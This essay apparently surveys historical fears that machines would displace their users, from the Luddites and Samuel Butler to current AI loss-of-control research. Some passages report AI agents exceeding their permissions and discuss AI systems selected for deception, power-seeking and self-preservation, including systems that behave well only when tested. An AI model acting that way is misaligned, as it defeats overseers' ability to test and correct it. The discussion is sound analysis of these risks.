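# Historical fears that machines would outcompete or displace the people who use them

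## What it means for a machine to displace its user

The fear that machines will outcompete or displace the people who use them has recurred in writing about industry, war and computing since the early nineteenth century. Textile workers feared for their wages. The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that people were building the species that would succeed them, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good expected computers to outthink their designers. American officials during the Cold War worried that the Soviet Union would plan its economy by computer. In 2025 and 2026 some researchers and officials have warned that competition between states will push governments to hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). The people who issued these warnings feared quite different things, which a summary such as "the machines will replace us" would obscure.

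Six terms help to keep the differences in view.

- Automation is the performance by a machine of a task that a person used to do.
- Autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects its own actions without a person approving each one.
- Delegation is a deliberate transfer of a decision from a person to a machine.
- Displacement is the loss by people of a role (worker, commander, ruler, dominant species) to a machine that now fills it.
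- Outcompeting is displacement that happens because those who use the machine, or the machines themselves, win out over those who do not, with nobody having to intend the result.
- Loss of control is a state of affairs in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace a machine at a cost they can bear.

Delegation is intentional, but a person may misjudge how much they are handing over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegating well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes the difficulty that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, work from vague instructions and so have more discretion than older machines with a fixed set of actions.

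### A thermostat, a loom and a warning computer

In the early 1880s a janitor kept interrupting the lessons of Warren Johnson, a teacher in Wisconsin, to read the temperature before going down to adjust the furnace dampers. Johnson Controls' *Our Founder* dates Johnson's patent for a remedy to 1883. Unlike a modern thermostat, the device automated only the measuring. According to the WSJ Society's *W. S. Johnson First Patented Invention*, it rang a bell in the basement when a room grew too warm or too cold, and the janitor still moved the damper.

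*Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015), an essay on military robots, argues that the word "autonomous" mixes up three things: who can intervene, how complex the machine is, and which decision it makes. For intervention, Scharre uses a scheme that CNAS (2015), the American think tank where he worked, also set out. A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" if it proceeds but the person can halt it, and "out of the loop" if the person cannot intervene. A toaster and a landmine are both simple switches that leave people out of the loop once somebody has set them, and they differ only in their task. A modern thermostat running in an empty house has a lot of autonomy, but only over a very small decision, which its owner has delegated and can take back by turning a dial.

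The power loom had almost no autonomy and did far more damage. Edmund Cartwright invented his in 1785, and Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers* reports that an unskilled boy could weave three and a half pieces on a power loom while a skilled weaver made one by hand. The power loom's cloth was also better. An 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook explains that the steam loom struck the cloth with the same force every time, which no weaver could manage, and that manufacturers who saw the result felt "a consciousness that their own workmen cannot equal it". The economic historian Allen describes in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* how the price of cloth fell and a golden age for hand weavers gave way to poverty and unemployment. According to Cottontown, a Lancashire local-history site, they earned £2.00 a week in 1805, in decimal money, but few earned as much as 35p by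 the 1820s. Mill owners often kept hand weavers on alongside the new looms and laid them off first when trade was bad.

The power loom simply outcompeted the hand weaver. The mill owner wanted cheaper cloth, the customer bought it, and neither had to wish the weaver harm. But the weaver never used the power loom. A different workforce tended the looms and did a different job, which supports the remark by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". So a machine can displace someone who declined it or could not afford it, and it can also displace the person using it. The two cases need different evidence, and each matters separately for states. A government without AI that falls behind a rival is in the weaver's position. A government that adopts AI and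 then finds that it no longer makes its own decisions is more like the officer in the next example.

Suppose a computer combines satellite and radar data and reports that missiles are on the way. An officer has a few minutes to check the report and tell his superiors whether to believe it. On Scharre's scheme he is in the loop, because the computer only reports and leaves the judgement to him. But he cannot see the missiles himself, and most of what he could check the report against comes from other machines.

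Civil aviation engineers have considered a milder form of displacement. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, forbids systems that remove the user from command. It also advises that automation should not be able to veto the user except when the user has too little time to decide, as is normally the case for a missile officer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from nuclear warning, and the size of the effect surely does not carry over, but the result suggests how an officer could keep his title and formal authority while the decision itself moved to the machine. The nuclear example also shows that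 loss of control can depend on how much time people have. Engineers can repair or scrap the warning computer over a year, but not during the few minutes of a warning.

### Why people disagree about loss of control

Of the six terms, loss of control is the hardest to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. Some writers reserve the term for machines more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some definitions require that no clear path back exists, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees: a "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily, a "bounded" loss that they can contain only with great difficulty and expense, and a "strict" loss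 as severe and permanent as human extinction. The definition matters in practice because a Californian statute and the European code already oblige developers to deal with the risk. In China, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI, so two governments could agree to prevent loss of control and mean different things by it.

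In the loosest usage, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails has technically produced a loss-of-control event, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports and found that in 20 the surrounding environment had allowed an agent's out-of-scope action to take effect, which he calls realised loss of control. If loss of control is defined by the cost of regaining it, an agent that oversteps its permissions and then stops for good when its operator cuts it off has misbehaved, perhaps badly, but people have not lost control of it. This definition is close to that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which sets the line where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible", and it has the advantage of applying to looms and warning systems as well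 as to AI.

Its weak point is the word "they", because a cost that the mill owner could bear would have ruined the weaver. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and by treating it as always relative to who holds it and at what level. By this definition, the weaver lost control of his living while the mill owner kept control of the loom. The paper also argues that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any machine gaining it. It draws on a 2024 paper by Bales that separates three ways for AI to disempower people: exercising power over them, undermining their ability to get what they need, and playing the key role in determining humanity's future.

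The report on AI safety also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so widely that they stop making the important decisions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as causes of the passive kind, which links the fear of being outcompeted to the fear of losing control. Each ministry or firm may delegate on purpose and for good reasons, without anybody choosing how much is delegated overall. Chin and colleagues connect their work to a similar argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe a gradual loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could also bring about a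 loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

### Six claims inside one fear

With these terms in hand, "machines will replace us" comes apart into six claims.

| Claim | Who loses the role | Mechanism | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species: machines evolve into a rival species | Humanity, as the dominant species | People keep the better machines and discard the worse, until machines no longer need them | People intend each improvement; nobody intends the succession |
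| Labour: machines make labour worthless | Workers | Machines do the work for less than a wage that people can live on | Employers intend cheaper output, rarely the unemployment |
| Intelligence: machines become more intelligent than their makers | The makers, then everyone else | Machines learn, or design better machines, faster than people can follow | Designers intend the intelligence, usually not its consequences |
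| Rival state: another state's machines defeat ours | A state, its army or its industry | The rival adopts a decisive technology first | Yes, the rival does |
| Command: machines take over command | Officers, ministers, heads of government | People delegate because the machine is faster or judges better, and cannot take the decision back | People intend the delegation, seldom its permanence |
| Choice: technology as a whole escapes choice | Everyone, governments included | Competition punishes whoever refuses a technology | No |

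The rival-state claim is usually a gap claim, meaning a claim that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, in a decisive technology. It differs from the other claims because people stay in charge throughout and the machine is only their tool. The claim about choice is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

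Evidence about whether machines replace workers, whatever it shows, will tell us very little about the officer and his screen. The economist David Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 1821, quoted in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), that if machinery could do all the work of labour "there would be no demand for labour". This is a conditional claim about wages, and machinery could meet the condition without being generally intelligent or commanding anyone. The current evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that find no effect on overall employment, and others that find falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

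Writers often join the claims into a chain. The clearest early example is Cade's 1966 argument, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes at length. Cade supposes that a state builds a machine with superhuman judgement. The state will want full value from the machine, so it will consult it on national policy. Restricting the machine's data would make its advice worse, but lifting the restrictions would in effect surrender the country to its judgement. A country under such leadership would rise to dominate the others, so the major nations must choose between accepting "mechanical ministers" and submitting to states that already have them.

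Each step in that argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The machine might not be possible. The dilemma over data assumes that a machine must either be denied data or end up in control, although ministers have always taken advice from people who knew more than they did. The advantage has to be large, and it has to arrive quickly enough that other states can neither copy the machine nor hold out against it. The states also have to be unable to agree on limits and check that the others keep them.

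### A timeline, 1811 to 2026

Many of the entries up to 1993 follow lukeprog's chronology. The last column names the claim that each event mainly concerns.

| Year | Event | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | Textile workers in Nottinghamshire, soon known as Luddites, begin breaking knitting frames | Labour |
| 1821 | Ricardo writes that machinery able to do all work would end the demand for labour | Labour |
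| 1863 | Butler's "Darwin among the Machines" calls machines humanity's successors | Species |
| 1921 | Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* shows artificial workers wiping out humanity | Species |
| 1930 | John Maynard Keynes warns of "technological unemployment", job losses that outrun new work | Labour |
| 1947 | In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", machines built to protect people end up running their lives | Command |
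| 1948 | Norbert Wiener names cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines | Labour |
| 1949 | John von Neumann describes automata that build automata more complex than themselves | Intelligence |
| 1951 | Turing expects machines to take control at some stage | Intelligence |
| 1954 | Jacques Ellul argues in *La Technique* that technique has become autonomous | Choice |
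| 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, and Americans fear a technological gap | Rival state |
| 1962 | Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, warns of the Soviet commitment to cybernetics | Rival state |
| 1964 | The authors of "The Triple Revolution" warn President Johnson that automation will separate income from jobs | Labour |
| 1965 | Good coins "intelligence explosion" for machines designing ever better machines | Intelligence |
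| 1966 | Cade's argument and D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* both link superpower rivalry to rule by computer | Rival state, command |
| 1970 | Good argues that switching off the power may not stop an ultraintelligent machine | Intelligence |
| 1983 | Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judges a computer's missile warning to be false | Command |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec writes that intelligent machines threaten humanity, which has little choice but to build them | Intelligence, choice |
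| 1993 | Vernor Vinge argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined | Intelligence |
| 2012 | A Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons | Command |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Intelligence |
| 2017 | Vladimir Putin tells students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world | Rival state |
| 2023 | Heads of AI companies sign a one-sentence warning of extinction from AI | Not specified |
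| 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Command |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence over economies and states | Labour, command, choice |
| 2026 | A United Nations panel, as Bouke reports, calls agents that exceed their limits an early warning | Command |

### How to tell whether a warning changed a decision

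A list of dates cannot show that officials listened to a warning. A warning gives officials a framing, which is a way of describing a technology that makes some responses look necessary and others pointless. If the only choice is Cade's, between mechanical ministers and foreign domination, building the machine looks necessary and negotiating limits looks pointless. Four tests help to show whether such a framing shaped a particular decision.

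1. The decision-makers met the framing. A briefing paper with their name on the distribution list is good evidence; the fact that a book sold well is poor evidence.
2. They acted after meeting it. Officials sometimes settle on a programme first and pick up the frightening description later, when they have to sell it.
3. They gave it as a reason. A private memorandum counts for more here than a speech, because a speech is meant to persuade and may use whatever argument the audience will like.
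4. No rival explanation does as well. A ministry that buys computers after a scare about a rival's computers may have wanted them anyway, for payroll or for designing weapons.

The last test is the hardest to pass, and enthusiasts for an idea tend to skip it. A framing that fails a test may still have had an effect, since officials leave many of their reasons unwritten, but the claim that it had influence remains a guess.

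Ricardo is a convenient test case, although he changed his mind rather than a policy. He had thought machinery good for workers, but in 1821 he announced that it could harm them. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* reports that he had seen the effects of power looms at first hand while serving on a parliamentary committee on the poor laws, and concludes that this "likely influenced" him. He saw the evidence before he changed his view, but the third test is still open because the influence is only "likely". On the fourth test, there is a serious rival explanation. Ricardo's chapter on machinery cites John Barton, whose 1817 pamphlet argued that investment in machinery need not raise the demand for labour. The looms may well have influenced Ricardo, but he could have reached the same conclusion from reading Barton alone.

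## Machines as a species that competes with humans

Ricardo worried about looms that mill owners owned and controlled. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand, asked whether machines as a whole might one day escape human control. His question depended on two earlier ideas. The first was that machines can make machines. The French writer Fontenelle had treated this as absurd in 1683, remarking that two watches will lie side by side all their lives without producing a third. But in Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby*, the narrator sees "machines making machines" in industrial Manchester and finds the sight rather awful. The second idea was natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

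*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), Taylor and Dorin's history of thought about self-reproducing machines, credits the American botanist Asa Gray with perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology. In July 1860 Gray imagined boats that could "engender". Their owners would keep the best rigs and rudders, and the inferior boats would gradually go out of use, like extinct species. Gray meant the comparison only to explain Darwin's theory, and Butler later turned it into a prediction about machines.

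### Butler's three accounts

Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared under the name Cellarius in the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, and was reprinted in his posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler traces machinery from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, an enormous steamship, and observes that this "mechanical kingdom" has developed far faster than animals or plants. He argues that people are creating their "own successors" because they daily give machines more power and more means of regulating themselves. Self-regulation, in his view, will do for machines what intellect did for people.

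Butler expects these successors to treat people kindly. He thinks people will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will be better off for it, because the machines will need people to feed them, mend them and build the next generation, so neither race could do without the other. He concedes that machines may eventually reproduce on their own, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines", but he thinks that day is remote. He nonetheless calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that people are already slaves.

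*A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, from the newsletter Pessimists Archive, describes the machines that succeed humans in Butler's letter as "hostile creatures". This misreads the letter, in which neither side bears the other ill will. People lose their position to machines because they keep improving them, and they welcome each improvement.

Two years later, back in London, Butler sent the Press a second article that contradicted the first. The Press printed *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night-work") on 29 July 1865. In it Butler calls it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect their triumph, and he blames the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now describes machines as extra limbs. He argues that an ape that learned to carry a stick had added a limb to its body, and that over a very long time it learned to walk upright by using the stick.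 By the same reasoning, an umbrella is an organ, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

If machines are limbs, they can no more compete with mankind than a hand can compete with its owner, but they can widen the differences between people. Butler argues, deadpan, that rich and poor now differ more in physical organisation than the supposed races of mankind do, because a rich man can use a thousand horse-power to get what he wants, while a poor man has only his own strength. On this view, the rivalry is between people who have machines and people who lack them, as it was between the mill owner and the hand weaver.

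The third account is in a satirical novel, *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (Butler, 1872), about a traveller who reaches a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. Three chapters called "The Book of the Machines" give extracts from the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. This treatise presents machines as parasites, which, in a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote, have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The treatise-writer complains that people spend endless labour on making machines breed better because they believe it benefits them. The writer also fears that if machines make the weak as capable as the strong, selection will stop favouring physical strength and the human race may degenerate.

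The Erewhonians act on the warning by scrapping every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agree on after years of arguing over a type of mangle used by washerwomen. They also fight a civil war over the matter. A rival treatise in the novel defends machines as extra limbs. Butler confirmed in his 1901 preface that he based this treatise on his 1865 article, so *Erewhon* contains both sides of his disagreement with himself.

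### How far Butler was joking

Much of this is comic. The 1863 letter offers its subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society, and *Lucubratio Ebria* opens with the writer's late-night glass of hot whisky and water. Taylor and Dorin report that commentators have disagreed over whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler, attributed the uncertainty to Butler's technique and praised him for "muddling up the actual and the impossible".

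Butler was probably not mocking Darwin. In December 1862 he had published a dialogue in the Press defending the *Origin*, and *Canterbury Pieces* prints a letter in which Darwin recommends the dialogue to an editor for its "clear and accurate" view of his theory. When reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin look absurd, Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition, dated June 1872. He said his target was a different book, which he accused of a "specious misuse of analogy" but declined to name. In a letter to Darwin the month before, he had identified it as *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler. In the same letter he called the theory that machines would supplant people obviously absurd and said he had first developed it for fun.

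The letter looks decisive, but Butler was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended, so he had every reason to make light of the theory. His record is also more mixed than the letter suggests. On 1 July 1865 a London paper, the Reasoner, published his enlarged version of "Darwin Among the Machines". Four weeks later the Press published his article calling the same theory a mistake. In the preface of 1901 he wrote that the idea of machines as limbs had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be "quite sound". So he seems to have taken most seriously the idea of machines as limbs, which he had introduced with a glass of whisky. He probably never expected machines to rule the world, but the argument that they will could be a good one even if he meant it as a joke.

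### The argument in five premises

Put without the steam engines' courtship, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines vary from one design to the next.
2. Later machines inherit the features of earlier ones.
3. Some designs spread faster than others.
4. What makes a design spread need not be good for people.
5. People cannot stop the process without giving up benefits that they are unwilling to lose.

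If all five hold, the most common machines will be those that spread well, whether or not they serve people, and people will keep building them.

Engineers vary machines on purpose, whereas the variations in Darwin's theory arise regardless of what the animal needs. This difference mostly makes machines improve faster.

The second looked weaker in Butler's day because no steam engine could produce another on its own, which is why Gray had to write "if boats could engender". Butler answers in *Erewhon* that some plants cannot reproduce without bees, yet nobody concludes that they have no reproductive system, and that only some members of an ant colony breed. He argues that a complicated machine resembles "a city or society" and that nearly every machine in existence was made partly by other machines. The design passes from one generation to the next, and it can do so through drawings, workshops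 and people's heads. The reply works, but it also implies that people can refuse to take part for as long as machines depend on them to reproduce.

The American writer Wilford Hall objected in 1891 that no inventor expects a machine to evolve inventions more complex than itself. In their survey *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) note that the mathematician John von Neumann later showed this reasoning to be fallacious. But von Neumann's result concerned what is possible in principle, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet built the large self-reproducing machines of the early stories. Computer viruses, which do copy themselves, were among the closest examples they could give.

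On the third premise a little arithmetic helps. Suppose design A starts with a share *p* of all the machines in use and design B has the rest. If A multiplies *r* times as fast as B each year, then after *n* years the ratio of A to B is

*r*ⁿ × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With a starting share of 1% and an advantage of 10% a year (*r* = 1.1), A overtakes B after about 48 years. With an advantage of 50%, it takes a little over 11. The formula has no term for whether A is good for anybody, which is Butler's point, but it also has no term for people. It describes competition between machines, such as the watches that Butler expected to drive clocks to extinction, and replacing a clock with a watch displaced nobody. Machines compete with people only where both need the same thing, such as a job, a command, fuel or land. In his letter, Butler moves from competition between machines to competition between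 machines and people without arguing for the step.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and the obvious objection to that premise is that people do the selecting. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years, and sheep have not displaced them. In a 1910 editorial, the American Theosophical newsletter *Century Path* objected that machines, unlike organisms, need conscious human selection. It was responding to the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had argued that machines and organisms both evolve towards a more efficient use of energy. Butler had nearly conceded the point in his 1863 letter, where he wrote that "subservience to the use of man" has done for machines what natural selection has done for animals and plants. If usefulness to people decides which machines survive, one would expect the survivors to be useful to people.

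Butler replies in *Erewhon* through the treatise-writer, who says that machines cannot fight one another as animals do, so they have got people to fight for them. An owner who keeps the worse machine when his competitors have bought the better one falls behind and may be ruined. So the buyer does choose, but he chooses whatever will keep him in business, without considering the good of mankind, as happened when the power loom spread.

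The reply is not enough to support Butler's conclusion. Selection for profit can harm people who have no say in the purchase, as the loom ruined the weavers. But the loom still had to serve the mill owner and his customers, because nobody would buy a machine that served no one. Breeders also choose sheep for profit, and they remain in charge of the flock because they can see what they are getting and get rid of any animal they dislike. Selection by buyers endangers the buyers themselves only if they can no longer tell a bad machine from a good one, or if the machines begin to multiply without them.

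Butler's 1862 dialogue on Darwin contains an example of the second possibility, though he never applied it to machines. One speaker recalls that quail were plentiful in New Zealand until settlers brought cats from Europe. People had kept cats for thousands of years, but that did not protect the quail once the cats were breeding on the sheep runs without human selection. The livestock comparison is therefore reassuring only for animals whose breeding people still control.

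The fifth premise, as Butler states it, is the weakest. He offers only two courses, destroying every machine or complete servitude, and treats any reluctance to destroy them all as proof of servitude. But people can depend on something, such as wheat, without being its slave, and they can give up one machine and keep the rest. Even the Erewhonians keep machines that are more than 271 years old. Most other writers also leave out this middle course. In the works that Taylor and Dorin surveyed, only Karel Čapek, in whose play *R.U.R.* the making of robots depends on a secret formula, discusses at any length the idea that people might control how machines reproduce. The physicist J. D. Bernal touched on it in 1929, when he expected people to use artificial life as a helper and not let it "evolve freely except for experimental purposes". It is harder to say whether competition would let people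 keep to such a rule, and Butler's best point on this is his remark about the owner who falls behind.

### The breeder disappears

If the argument fails because people control selection, a writer who wants it to succeed has to take that control away. Writers who used the idea after Butler did this in several ways.

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, gave a paper called "Ye Machine" to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He wanted to find out how far mechanics could explain the mind, and he imagined a machine whose brain was a set of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, a band between them tightened, so that moving one would later tend to move the other. This was how the machine learned to associate things. Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, with small accidental differences. In the passage that Taylor and Dorin quote,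 the descendants best suited to their surroundings "would supply themselves most easily with fuel" and so last longest. At one point Marshall imagines a powerful machine digging its own coal. Because the environment selects the machines and buyers play no part, he fully answers the livestock objection, but only by assuming a machine that can already feed and reproduce itself.

George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), contains a short chapter in which the narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the less skilled out of work first and the most intellectual last. Eliot's own addition is that if a machine does everything better without consciousness, selection will do nothing to preserve consciousness, and the earth may fill with beings that carry on "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions" with nobody there to enjoy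 them. Butler had imagined mankind's machine successors as serene and contented, so that something of value would outlive mankind, but Eliot's narrator does not expect this. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she may have been alluding to it on purpose, but they also show that she knew enough of the science and the scientists to have reached the idea on her own.

In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata", published in the magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929, the machines design their own offspring. Their evolution therefore no longer depends on engineers or buyers, and it can speed up because each generation can improve the next on purpose. Wright's narrator repeats Butler's false choice and thinks that only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented the outcome.

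In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines succeed humans without fighting them, whereas the other stories combine succession with conflict. People and intelligent machines live together peacefully, the people contributing creativity and the machines logic, until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a better machine to resist them, which leads to a still better one, and the last in the series defeats the invaders. By then no people are left, but one of the last two had taken comfort in the thought that "the children of men still live". A reader who shares that comfort will not regard being succeeded as a loss, and the five premises leave open whether it is one.

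Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) gives people a believable reason to let their machines develop without them. Towards the end of a long war between East and West, the losing Western side builds killer robots to save itself. Each generation is more capable than the one before, and soon the robots can repair and manufacture themselves. They become too dangerous for their designers to go near, so the designers leave them alone. New kinds appear that look like human beings, and they kill soldiers of both armies. By the end the different kinds have started to make weapons to use against one another. The West loses control of its robots without ever choosing to, because at each step it decides that the next improvement is worth the risk to avoid defeat, as an army in that position might well do. In 1958 the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published a similar story, in which small robots let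 loose on an island compete to become better weapons and finally kill their inventor.

Dick's story is a thought experiment about incentives and offers no evidence that weapons can evolve. Its strength is that it connects the fifth premise to the fourth. People in a war may find it too dangerous to stop, and by continuing they lose the ability to select. The story is weakest on the factory, because an army that leaves its weapons to build themselves must also leave them the mines, the power supply and the transport, and the other army has every reason to bomb all three.

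Taylor and Dorin conclude that most of these writers saw the rise of ever more intelligent machines as inevitable. That conclusion describes only the works they surveyed. They searched mainly in English, and they acknowledge a possible dystopian bias in works written predominantly by young white men. In a later afterword, Taylor added three people the book had left out, including the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy, so the survey did have gaps. Stories in which engineers notice the problem in time and fix it are also hard to sell to magazines such as *Weird Tales*, so the number of gloomy stories is weak evidence of how likely a gloomy outcome is.

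### Hendrycks and his critics

Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the argument again in 2023 in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, the retention of traits across generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. These are Butler's first three premises. Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet them because developers train many versions, build new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Software also avoids the old difficulty about reproduction, because a program can be copied without a workshop.

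Hendrycks bases the fourth premise on competition between companies and between armed forces. Each will prefer the systems that get results, and those may be the ones that deceive, gather power and preserve themselves. He calls such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, which describes what a trait does and does not require selfish feelings. He also considers whether the machines would be kind, as Butler had cheerfully predicted. Animals often cooperate because each has something to offer the other, but Hendrycks argues that people will have little to offer once AI systems can do everything faster and more cheaply. Butler's reassurance of 1863 depended on the machines' need for stokers and mechanics, and he said it would last only until the machines could reproduce without help.

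Hendrycks does not accept Butler's version of the fifth premise. He concludes that people should intervene early, and he proposes remedies that include systems with built-in constraints and institutions that reward cooperation.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent agents with foresight direct it, they argue, the less reason there is to expect it to produce the ruthless traits of wild animals. They compare the development of AI to domestication. Breeders can select for docility, and companies that want obedient products have an incentive to do the same, even in a fierce market. But they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if advanced AI systems went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

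The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both think the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich are right that a competitive market does not by itself produce selfish machines, and Hendrycks infers selfishness from competition too quickly. But Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI development to domestication has a gap, because a breeder can select only for traits he can observe. A sheep cannot pretend to be docile, but an AI system that behaves well only when tested will pass the same tests as one that always behaves well, and its developer will copy it just as readily. So how well domestication protects people depends on how good the developers' tests are.

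"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes part of the same argument without assuming that machines reproduce. It applies Butler's point about mutual dependence to institutions instead of engines. The paper argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that this incentive weakens as AI takes over the work.

### What came of the warning

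No government is known to have adopted a policy because of Butler's writing about machines, although the government in his novel *Erewhon* adopts his programme. Butler recalled that the book's first edition sold out in about three weeks, after one publisher's reader had judged it unlikely to be popular, but these sales are not evidence that any minister read it.

Butler influenced other writers. Forster acknowledged a debt to him, and Taylor and Dorin note that in the 1950s Alan Turing referred to Butler by name when he discussed machines overtaking people. According to Pessimists Archive, people think that Butler's 1863 letter inspired the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Marshall's paper could have influenced very few people, because it was not published until 1994.

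Hendrycks was much closer to people with power. In May 2023 his organisation published a one-sentence warning of extinction from AI, which the heads of several AI companies signed, so his argument could at least have reached some important decision-makers. But the warning does not explain why AI might cause extinction or mention selection. The signatures are evidence that these executives took the danger seriously, or wanted to appear to, but they could have signed without ever hearing the evolutionary argument.

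## Workers replaced by the machines they tend

Governments responded when workers feared that machines threatened their wages. In 1812 the British Parliament made breaking a knitting frame a capital crime, and in 1964 the US Congress set up a commission to find out whether automation was putting Americans out of work.

### What the Luddites broke

The Luddite attacks on machines began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, they spread to Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire in 1812, and later to Leicestershire and Derbyshire. The attackers claimed to follow Ned Ludd, a leader who did not exist. They also petitioned, held public protests and wrote to officials and manufacturers. English workers had broken machines from time to time since the second half of the seventeenth century.

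In Nottinghamshire the Luddites broke stocking frames, a type of hand-worked knitting machine already more than two hundred years old. Framework knitters earned their living on these machines, so they are unlikely to have objected to the machines themselves. In a declaration reprinted in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the knitters threaten only frames that make "spurious articles", shoddy goods that were ruining the trade's reputation, and frames whose owners pay less than the agreed price. They also insist that the trade's old charter is still in force, because the people who got Parliament to override it had lied about their motives. The knitters wanted employers to follow the old rules on quality and pay, but they had few lawful ways to press for this because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned trade unions.

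In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machine itself. They finished woollen cloth by trimming it with heavy hand shears, and a shearing frame let far fewer men do the same work. A fair price list might have satisfied the Nottinghamshire knitters, but it would have done little for a cropper whose employer no longer needed him. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes John Sykes's account of machine-breaking at Linthwaite, near Huddersfield.

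Parliament treated both groups as criminals. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records that on 17 February 1812 one member told the Commons he would have liked to support the government, given the alarming state of Nottingham, but could not vote for this bill. Hansard also records that at the third reading, three days later, another member asked whether the bill would do anything to stop the attacks. Parliament passed the bill. Under *The Frame Breaking Act* of 1812, anyone who wilfully broke a stocking or lace frame, or machinery that spun wool or cotton for the stocking and lace trade, was to "suffer Death". Parliament repealed the Act in 1813 with a second *Frame Breaking Act*, and brought the death penalty back in 1817 with *Punishment of persons destroying stocking or lace frames*.

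The Luddites influenced these laws, since the government proposed the first one in response to their attacks. But members of Parliament were voting to protect property. They did nothing about pay or shoddy stockings and put no limit on shearing frames.

### Ricardo's capitalist builds a machine

The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery and came to support the workers' complaint. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he wrote that the workers' opinion of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

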